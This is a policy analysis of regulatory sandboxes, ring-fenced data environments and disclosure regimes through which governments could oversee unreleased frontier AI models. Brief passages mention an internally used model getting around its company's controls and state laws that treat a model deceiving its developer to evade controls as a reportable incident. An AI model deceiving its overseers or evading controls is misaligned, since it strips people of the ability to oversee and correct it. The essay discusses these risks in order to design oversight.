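# Regulatory Sandboxes and Ring-Fenced Data for Confidential Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

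## Regulatory sandboxes, ring-fenced data and the secrets of frontier AI developers

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited legal arrangement that a public authority sets up so that a company can test an innovation under the authority's supervision, on agreed terms. A ring-fenced data environment is a separate, access-controlled technical workspace where people can use sensitive data or models but cannot take them out unchecked. Both are older than the current generation of AI. Financial regulators built sandboxes to help new firms reach the market, while statistical offices and health services built ring-fenced environments so that researchers could study confidential records. Both are now relevant to the problem of how a public authority can find out what the most advanced AI developers are building, before the public sees it, while protecting the secrets involved.

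### What a regulatory sandbox is

The word "sandbox" comes from programming, where it means an enclosed part of a computer system in which a program can run, and go wrong, without affecting anything outside. AI developers still use it in this sense, for instance when they confine an AI agent to a machine with no internet access. Financial regulators borrowed the idea from software, according to *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks such schemes. A regulatory sandbox is an agreement between a company and an authority, and the product under test may be serving real customers rather than being closed off from the outside world.

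The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, gave an early official description of regulatory sandboxes. Its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes a "safe space" for testing products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". It proposed that a firm without a licence could get a restricted one that covered only the test. A licensed firm could get a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, guidance on how the rules applied to it, or a waiver of particular rules. The FCA kept the right to close a trial, and the letters did not limit a firm's liability to its customers.

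The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own definition of a regulatory sandbox. Under *Chapter VI*, a competent authority sets up a "controlled framework" in which a company can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions where appropriate. The rest of the definition, quoted in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), adds a time limit, regulatory supervision and a sandbox plan, which is the agreed document that sets the test's aims, conditions, methods and safeguards. Participation is voluntary.

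Official bodies disagree on whether a sandbox has to relax any rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) describes a temporary waiver or some other flexibility as typical. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) treats a waiver as optional and the involvement of a competent authority as essential, and adds that sandboxes can be used in fields that no specific law yet covers. The Commission's definition suits advanced AI better. Where few binding rules apply to training a model, there is little to waive, so a definition that required waivers would exclude many of the supervised tests a regulator might most want to run.

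The authority's presence also separates a sandbox from a testbed. The Commission describes a testbed as a facility for developing and testing a product, with an emphasis on technical performance and usually no link to regulation. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a technical sandbox, which sits outside the formal legal framework, from a regulatory one, in which the company works directly with the authority. An EU implementing regulation already applies this distinction to public-sector software, sending purely technical experiments to testbeds or innovation labs. A developer that measures in its own laboratory how often a model gives dangerous chemistry advice is using a testbed. The same measurement becomes part of a sandbox when an authority agrees the plan beforehand, supervises the work and draws regulatory lessons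 from it.

Legal advice is narrower still, because it only clarifies the law, while a sandbox should also produce evidence about the product. Often an innovator only needs to know which rules apply to its product, and the Commission accepts that guidance may then be enough. In practice, advice and sandboxes overlap, because guidance was among the FCA's original tools and some AI sandboxes offer little else. Buscemi and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a "core" form, centred on legal and procedural oversight, from an "extended" form that adds structured technical testing.

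### From finance to AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Some histories therefore date the first sandbox to 2015, when it was proposed, and others to 2016. In the first year the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed the British model, and more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s, according to a count cited by Buscemi and colleagues. The idea also spread from finance to transport, energy, telecommunications and health.

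Sandboxes for AI products followed, and the UK and Norway had them by 2022. The AI Act then required every EU member state to have at least one, though companies don't have to use them. Marcelin reports that in August 2025 only Spain had one running. The original deadline was August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, summarised by the European Parliament, moved it to 2 August 2027. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level. Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and the US state of Utah are among the other places with sandboxes, on widely differing terms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

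The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) gives the broadest count, listing 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. In January 2025 the same organisation had counted 31 national ones. Most of the increase comes from wider counting. According to the newer survey's dates, 69 of the 90 schemes had started by the end of 2024, and 21 opened between then and May 2026. The newer survey includes schemes where AI is one technology among several, such as Japan's general sandbox, and some that are not called sandboxes. The oldest entry, from 2015, is a cloud computing platform at the US Food and Drug Administration.

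The Datasphere Initiative classes 49 of the 90 sandboxes as regulatory and 23 as "operational", meaning that they provide data, software or computing facilities for testing and need not involve a regulator. The other 18 are hybrids, which combine supervision with a technical environment. Confidential oversight of advanced AI would probably require a hybrid, the least common of the three types.

### Frontier developers and horizon scanning

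A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas older systems each did one job. The companies that qualify change over time, because a model that leads the field one year can be ordinary two years later.

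Most sandboxes were designed for companies unlike frontier developers. The AI Act includes special measures for start-ups and small firms, and the OECD toolkit takes as its standard case an entrepreneur who meets a legal barrier and asks the regulator for room to experiment. With a frontier developer, the regulator is more likely to make the request, because the company may need no permission to train its next model and the regulator wants early knowledge of it. The toolkit calls this a "regulator-driven" sandbox and notes that the authority must first make the case for it. That case is harder to make when the usual incentive, regulatory relief, is worth little to a company that faces few rules. Regulators also need the expertise to supervise sandboxes with frontier-level systems in them. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* lists how public institutions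 can build that expertise among the questions that officials and experts raised at a workshop.

Officials use this early knowledge for horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new capabilities, risks and opportunities, so that they can prepare policy. If a regulator learns in spring that a model still in training can find serious software flaws without help, it has some months to warn hospitals and power companies before an autumn release. Officials can do part of this work from public material, such as research papers, published test scores and purchases of computer chips. But the most direct evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company training it.

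### What "ring-fenced" means here

"Ring-fenced" has no settled technical meaning. In banking it refers to the separation of ordinary deposits from riskier business, and in public finance to money reserved for one purpose. People who work with confidential data use several terms with overlapping meanings, including secure enclaves, trusted research environments, data safe havens and clean rooms. The OECD describes operational sandboxes as places that host data and give access to it under controlled conditions, which is close to what others call a ring-fenced environment. The FCA's 2015 proposal included something similar, a "virtual sandbox" in which a firm could try out a product on public data, or on data from other firms, without entering the real market.

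Here, a ring-fenced environment means only the workspace, regardless of who runs it or what legal scheme applies, and it may hold models as well as data. In a simple version, the owner loads the material into the workspace, and an approved analyst logs in and runs a calculation there. A second person inspects the result before it leaves, while the material stays inside. A regulatory sandbox doesn't need such a workspace if no sensitive material is shared, and many ring-fenced environments operate without a regulator.

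### Three sets of secrets

The developer's secrets are its model weights, its methods and its unreleased results. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Methods include a particular mixture of training data, or a technique that improves a model's reasoning. A method can be harder to protect than the weights. The weights are an enormous file that can be kept on a locked system, but an official may hear the key idea of a method in one meeting and remember it for years, perhaps in a later job with a competitor. An unreleased result might be an internal test showing that a model due in six months far outperforms its rivals.

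Much of this material qualifies as a trade secret. The EU and the United States define trade secrets similarly, as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value for that reason, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The last condition makes the terms of disclosure important, because a company that passes information to outsiders who owe it no duty of confidence may weaken its legal protection.

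Some of it is also an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. An example is a transcript in which a model gives workable instructions for making a toxin. A leaked trade secret mainly hurts its owner, who was free to publish it anyway, but the harm from a hazardous transcript falls on other people, so the developer's consent is not enough to justify publishing it.

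The regulator also has secrets to protect. One kind is the held-out test, which the regulator keeps from the developer so that nobody can train a model to pass it. An example would be an unpublished set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. If the questions reach the developer, either deliberately or because they accidentally end up in training data, a later score may reflect memory or special preparation instead of general ability. The other kind is classified threat information, such as an intelligence report on the method of attack that a hostile group is pursuing. A test based on the report can reveal what the agency knows, even if the report itself stays secret.

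Frontier AI developers also hold secrets belonging to people and firms that may have no say in the oversight process. These include personal data, such as users' conversations with a chatbot, and licensed data, such as a newspaper archive that a publisher has supplied only for training. France's data protection authority dealt with personal data in its 2024 sandbox, where it worked with the public employment service on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it later recommended standard prompts telling users to enter as little personal data as possible, along with filters for sensitive terms. Keeping data in a secure environment does not fully solve this problem, because a model can itself reveal information. In a Singapore testing pilot that the OECD describes, a chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when testers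 wrote to it in Mandarin.

Running a held-out test on an unreleased model requires bringing the model and the test questions together, so protecting one party's secrets can expose the other's. Sending the model to the regulator puts the developer's most valuable asset outside its control, while sending the questions to the developer may permanently invalidate the test.

### The conflict over timing

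The regulator and the developer also want disclosure at different times. A regulator who sees only released models learns of a new capability when everyone else does, including those who would misuse it, and has to make policy for a product already in wide use. A developer who discloses earlier takes on avoidable risks. Each additional reader could leak the information to a competitor or a foreign state, and a frank account of a worrying test result may be used as evidence in a penalty case. Ordinary sandboxes already show a milder form of the problem. The Datasphere Initiative lists intellectual property, confidentiality, security and liability among the concerns that can keep companies out, and CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, advises regulators to protect commercially sensitive information to maintain trust. Many of the companies in those schemes wanted something from the regulator,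 whereas a frontier developer that wants nothing has more reason to keep quiet. The regulator cannot tell from that silence whether the developer had anything to report.

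## Choosing the legal arrangement for supervised testing

A government can offer a developer something in return for information it has not disclosed, or it can compel the developer to disclose it. Existing and proposed arrangements combine the two approaches to different degrees. We can compare them by asking whether participation is voluntary, what relief from the rules a participant gets, whether a frontier model itself can enter or only a product built on it, and what information the authority can demand.

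In most sandboxes, the difference between a model and a product hardly matters. A bank that enters a loan-scoring tool in a sandbox has one thing to test, and the regulator sees all of it. But a frontier developer trains a model first, often before deciding which products will use it. The capabilities a regulator most wants to know about early, such as skill at finding software flaws, belong to the model.

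### What can enter an EU sandbox

Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for "AI systems". The Act deals with general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter and treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and the GPT model behind it is only a component. The final text of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this distinction and still describes sandboxes as being for training and testing "innovative AI systems".

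A frontier developer can therefore enter the sandbox with an unreleased chatbot or coding agent, and the authority will learn something about the underlying model. But the authority tests the model with the product's instructions and filters in place, and these may block answers the model could otherwise give. A model that has no product yet has no clear route into the sandbox. Since the text mentions training, a developer could argue that a model still in training for a planned assistant qualifies. The developer would need sandbox officials to accept that reading, and officials in another member state might not.

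The sandbox offers only modest relief, since the Act's requirements still apply inside it. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Another provision lets participants reuse personal data, under strict conditions, to develop certain systems in the public interest. The protection from fines is less useful to a frontier developer, because the European Commission fines breaches of the rules on general-purpose models under a separate article, and it is unclear from Article 57 whether the protection extends to those fines.

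The amendment moves the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027 and allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to run a sandbox at EU level. It sets no start date or deadline for the EU sandbox, although the Commission's original proposal had included a start date. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described a sandbox that would operate from 2028 onwards. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, giving the AI Office this power.

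The scope of the EU-level sandbox suits frontier developers well because it covers systems based on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also covers AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI would go to the AI Office to test its own assistant, while a start-up testing a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's model would go to a national sandbox. Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company develops both the model and the system, including AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice.

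However, the AI Office must give priority access to start-ups, other small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps", which are companies that have just outgrown that category. The largest developers, whose products fall most clearly within the scope, would have the lowest priority, though this would matter little if few companies applied.

In December 2026, the Council of the EU agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, including those outside the AI Act. The Council asks member states to set clear conditions on liability, intellectual property and confidential information, and to have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm, The Brussels Times reported. It also encourages cross-border sandboxes. Council recommendations do not bind member states, but the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko sees the Commission's September proposal for this one as an attempt at bottom-up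 regulatory simplification (Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*). A member state could use the recommendation's principles to design a scheme that does admit models. It could not offer relief from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces those.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can act without a developer volunteering. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The second ground applies particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific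 panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The powers in Articles 91 and 92 have applied since 2 August 2026 and, unlike Article 57, cover the model directly. But the Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, so a developer could argue that neither article applies to a model it has not released. The Commission could reply that some duties clearly begin earlier. For example, a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. Until a court rules on the point, a regulator cannot be sure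 that it can rely on Articles 91 and 92 for early warning.

Before it uses either power, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which under Article 92 can cover the company's internal testing and safeguards. In practice this could resemble a sandbox for the model, since the two sides would privately discuss unpublished results. But the dialogue has no agreed plan or protection from fines, and the developer knows that a formal demand may follow.

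The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office a second set of compulsory powers over the same systems its sandbox would admit. It can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and keep relevant data. It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline, or by a binding decision backed by daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Its officials can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only inside the EU. Since the leading American companies train their models mostly elsewhere, the power to order access is likely to matter more than the power to inspect premises.

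The AI Office would therefore run a sandbox for systems whose developers it also investigates and fines. The amendment limits the use of information collected under the compulsory powers to the purposes of the AI Act, but enforcing the Act is one of those purposes. It contains no rule separating the staff who run the sandbox from those who bring cases. A developer's frank account of a worrying test result could therefore reach the officials who decide on penalties, unless the sandbox plan or later rules prevent it.

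### Waiving rules in Britain and the United States

The UK has no general AI law, so its plans focus on older laws that delay AI products. Its proposed AI Growth Lab would let companies deploy these products in live markets under close supervision, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of parliamentary records. The government asked for evidence on the proposal between October 2025 and January 2026. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a licence for each participant that would set permitted activities, risk thresholds, and reporting and audit duties. The Lab could stop a pilot immediately if new risks emerged or the company broke its conditions.

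The Lab would have no power over some laws, including those on consumer protection, health and safety, fundamental rights and intellectual property. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether these red lines would include safety obligations and why the government was reluctant to introduce safety duties through an AI bill. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that the Lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

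The government has so far launched something much smaller. In June 2026 it announced an advisory Growth Lab, starting with legal services, in which four regulators help companies navigate existing rules. Legal requirements "will remain the same", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The power to suspend laws depends on a planned Regulating for Growth Bill, and in July the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) still described this power as one that ministers would seek. Under the same guidance, the future sandboxes would be open to large and small firms.

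A frontier developer could use the British scheme to test a medical assistant that existing rules are delaying. It would have less reason to use the scheme to test its next model, because the process starts with legislation that blocks innovation, and little British legislation blocks the training of a model. Copyright law is the most obvious candidate, but intellectual property is among the protections that the Lab could not alter.

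The UK may soon have a compulsory route as well. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article on the news site UnHerd, that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament accepts it, the UK, like the EU, will have a voluntary scheme for products and a separate power over developers.

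In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would offer more relief than any of these. Companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal regulations that impede an AI product or service, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. Waivers would last two years at a time, up to ten years in total, and companies would have to agree to limit risks to consumers and safety, according to *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As of May 2026, the bill had not advanced past referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*.

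Critics regard the bill as disguised deregulation. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* had earlier objected that a small White House office could exempt individual businesses with little transparency or oversight. Cruz says in its defence that companies would experiment "within a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* points to safeguards against health, public safety and fraud risks.

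The safeguards distinguish the bill from simple repeal, because a company would have to promise something in return for its waiver. But a sandbox is also supposed to produce evidence about whether a rule is needed, and much of the case for the bill doesn't depend on that evidence. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that many of Cruz's public arguments, such as competition with China, apply equally to deregulating AI in general. Whether the critics are right would depend largely on how often OSTP refused applications.

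The bill has a more basic limitation for oversight of frontier models. Lawfare's examples of rules that business groups want to relax include the duty to explain why a lender refused credit, guidance on risk models in banks, and transport rules written for human drivers. These all govern the use of AI in a particular industry. A company seeking a waiver from one of them would have to discuss its lending or driving product, but would have no particular reason to discuss the model it plans to release next year.

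### Testing without relief in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox does not waive any rules. The country's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, opened it in 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools. The scheme brings together companies that use generative AI and specialist testing firms. They examine a working application in its setting, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. The application often runs on another company's model.

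Participants join to get help with a difficult technical task and evidence that may reassure their customers. The scheme therefore supports the Commission's view that a sandbox can work without waivers. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer would join one, because such a company already employs some of the best testers available and needs less help. An authority would have to offer something the developer lacks, such as tests based on classified threat information.

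### The American pre-release framework

The United States has the arrangement that deals most directly with unreleased frontier models, but its terms are secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it. The government would have up to 30 days to review a model before release, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

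The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the clause as a real rejection of an "FDA for AI", but adds that a government benchmark for dangerous capability is what a mandatory regime would need. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that voluntary rules can still have force when companies have their own reasons to sign up.

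Events soon tested how voluntary the framework was. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Access returned after nineteen days, once the company had agreed, among other things, to coordinate with the government on future models.

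Two weeks after the shutdown began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a report by the risk consultancy RANE. In early July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress in August 2026, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the treatment of Anthropic threatens every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, makes a similar charge, describing an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name.

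The administration gives a different account. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". By this account, the government was responding to a particular security problem rather than punishing a company for refusing a review. The timing also complicates the critics' case, because officials reportedly finished the framework only in early August, so neither Anthropic's shutdown nor OpenAI's delay took place under its final terms. The two cases show how much pressure the government can apply with other powers, but they provide little evidence of how the framework itself operates.

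Even so, "licensing" describes what happened in June and July 2026 better than "voluntary" does. One company waited for the government's approval before a general release, and another made promises about future models to get its products back. A developer deciding whether to take part would have had both cases in mind. In some respects it was worse off than under a formal licence, which normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal.

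The framework remains unpublished. *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare (Conner, 2026), listed some of the things that outsiders could not find out: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these matters to every regulator outside the United States. If the terms do restrict sharing, American developers may not be free to enter a European or British sandbox, however well designed it is.

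Some of this secrecy does not protect national security. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules for encryption long relied on public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Under a similar rule for AI, the government could publish the capability level that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without learning how to pass it.

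### What suits a frontier developer

The table compares the main arrangements. Some of them exist only as proposals.

| Arrangement | Voluntary? | Relief | Can a model itself enter? | What the authority can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes (due by August 2027) | Yes | Protection from AI Act fines if the company follows the plan | No clear route | What the plan requires, plus normal supervisory powers |
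| AI Office sandbox (no start date) | Yes | The same | No clear route, but it covers products built on the company's own model | What the plan requires, plus the AI Office's powers over those products |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No | None | Yes, though perhaps only after release | Documents, information and access to the model |
| UK AI Growth Lab (legal powers still planned in July 2026) | Yes | Temporary changes to selected laws | Aimed at products and services | Reports, monitoring and audits under a licence |
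| US SANDBOX Act (bill) | Yes | Waivers of federal rules for up to ten years | Aimed at products and services | Agreed measures to limit risk |
| Singapore's assurance sandbox | Yes | None | Aimed at applications | Cooperation in agreed tests |
| US pre-release framework | Officially yes, but disputed | None | Yes, before release | Up to 30 days' access; full terms secret |

Waivers are the strongest inducement when a developer wants to enter a heavily regulated industry. A company hoping to sell a medical assistant would benefit from the British or American proposal, and an authority could ask for information about the underlying model as a condition of the licence. But officials may come to value the information so much that they relax a rule that protects patients. The inducement also disappears once the company has its waiver.

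Singapore's approach avoids that danger because there is nothing to trade. It also needs little or no new legislation, so a government without an AI law could set up something similar quickly and train its staff in the process. Such a scheme would mostly show how existing models behave in ordinary products, which is useful for consumer protection but less useful for horizon scanning.

The best argument for an AI Office sandbox is that one authority would see both the product and the model. Officials supervising a test of an assistant could connect what they observe with the documents its developer must provide about its model. National sandboxes would remain the right place for the excluded products, such as AI in medical devices, where the national authority knows the industry better. In either case, the developer's main benefit is legal certainty before a European launch, so developers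 are likely to enter the sandbox late in development, with a nearly finished product.

Compulsory powers are the only way to get information from a developer that refuses to talk, but they work best when officials already know what to ask for. A company facing a formal demand will probably answer through its lawyers and provide only what the request covers, so the reply could easily omit an unexpected capability that nobody has asked about. Having the power may be more useful than using it, since a developer that expects a demand anyway has some reason to talk earlier and on friendlier terms.

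The American framework is the only arrangement here designed to give a government access to an unreleased frontier model. Its focus on cyber capabilities is narrow, and 30 days is enough to fix some urgent vulnerabilities but not to prepare a policy. A regulator that wanted longer notice could copy the early access, publish the terms and give them a statutory basis, so that developers would know what they were agreeing to. The EU could start from the existing structured dialogue under Article 92, which can cover a company's internal tests. The AI Office could invite developers to hold that dialogue before release, under a written plan that limits how its enforcement staff may use the answers.

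## Deciding what a developer should tell the regulator early

Any arrangement for early disclosure has to specify what the developer will disclose. If officials asked for everything, they would receive more than they could read, and a single leak would expose all of it. For horizon scanning, officials mainly need training plans, test results from models still in training, notice of models used only inside the company, and release dates.

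### What officials could do with each kind of information

Training plans give the earliest notice. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much computing power the new model will use. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. If officials learn that next year's models will use ten times as much, they can start slow work, such as hiring specialist testers or drafting a law. Knowing the data centre's location would help the people who plan electricity supply or protect sites from espionage. But computing power doesn't reveal what a model will be good at, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

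Test results during training are more specific. They can give hospitals early warning of new cyber threats, and a rising score on virology questions might lead a health ministry to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. These results can understate the eventual risk if later training greatly improves the model, or overstate it if the developer abandons the model. Officials should treat them as forecasts and delay expensive or irreversible measures until a later test confirms the result.

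Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. Staff may use them to write code or run experiments for the next model. Even before release, a spy could steal the weights, or a model with access to the company's systems could get around its controls. Internal use is also evidence about the pace of progress, since a model that does much of a company's research may help the next one arrive sooner. A government that knew about this use could help the company with security and revise its own timetable.

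A release date helps officials prepare in the short term, for example by putting staff on call, but without any test results they will not know what to prepare for.

### Two British proposals from 2023

In mid-2023, two groups of British researchers proposed ways for the government to get this information. Developers were publishing less at the time. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

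*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, suggested that the government give companies regulatory guidance "in exchange for forewarning" about what their systems could do and when they would deploy them. The government would provide this guidance through a regulatory sandbox or an advisory service run by several agencies. If companies did not volunteer the information, a law could require it for systems above a risk threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power. The institute also wanted the government to ask developers immediately for notice of large training runs. Frontier developers faced few rules in Britain in 2023 and therefore had little need for guidance, so the proposal depended heavily on the threat of a law.

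Mulani and Whittlestone worked out a voluntary pilot in more detail in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, after interviewing policy researchers, officials and staff at frontier developers. Each developer would send the government a "training run report" on its most important new models. Ideally, the first version would arrive at least a month before training and a fuller one at least a month before release. Developers would also update the report during training and after release. It would cover the computing power used, the number, type and location of the chips, the model's intended uses, and the results of all tests, including those for dangerous capabilities. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and send recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers.

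Shortly after three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone explained why the government would also need reports from developers. A report can include results from tests that the government lacks the skill to run and facts that nobody can discover by using the model, and it can arrive before the model is finished. They proposed two deadlines, one a month before training and the other a month before release. The first is more valuable because officials would also have the whole training period to prepare. The second would give them about as long as the current American framework allows.

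### What current rules require

Legislators have since made some early disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of certain models. Developers can show that they comply with the Act's other duties by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the United States, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main reporting duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

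| Information | EU (Act and code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | No duty | No duty |
| Test results during training | No routine duty before release | No duty | No duty |
| Internal use | Description in the model report, due at release | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same |
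| Release | Confidential report by release day, or up to 15 business days later with permission | Public report by release day | The same |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The EU notice comes closest to the training-run report. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total computing power before the main training run starts, so the two-week period can begin before training does. The notice need contain little more than that estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it. A developer that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk should also include the capabilities it expects, including forecast test scores, so the Commission learns most from developers that make this argument. The guidelines also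 treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that greatly improves an existing model would probably not have to send a second notice.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. They send this forecast to the AI Office unredacted, as part of their safety framework, within five business days of confirming the framework. A separate report on each model must describe how the company plans to develop it over the next six months and how its successors may differ. The report must also cover discoveries that could change the level of risk, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient.

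These forecasts and plans are the best material for horizon scanning that any of the three regimes requires, but much of it arrives late. The six-month plan comes with the model report, as the current model goes on sale. The code also requires companies to run lighter tests at set points during development, but they do not have to send the results to the AI Office at the time. A small amendment could require a short confidential notice whenever one of these tests shows that a model has reached a new risk level.

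The American laws give officials regular information about developers' internal use of their models. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the state Assembly, records that late amendments replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers in California can set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, but those in New York need the supervising office's agreement. In both states the summaries cover only catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they would not help officials prepare for job losses or a wave of small frauds.

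Most incident reports arrive after someone has been hurt. In both states, however, a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls counts as an incident even if no one is injured, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Horizon scanners look for this kind of early sign.

New York could probably require developers to give notice of training without a new statute, because the supervising office can make rules for additional reporting. A large developer must already file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts.

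### Objections to early disclosure

OpenAI's reasons for saying so little about GPT-4 were about publishing details, and telling a few officials in confidence is a smaller step than publishing them. Mulani and Whittlestone quote a 2023 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". But an executive risks little by saying so before anyone has settled what the company must reveal or what officials may do with the information.

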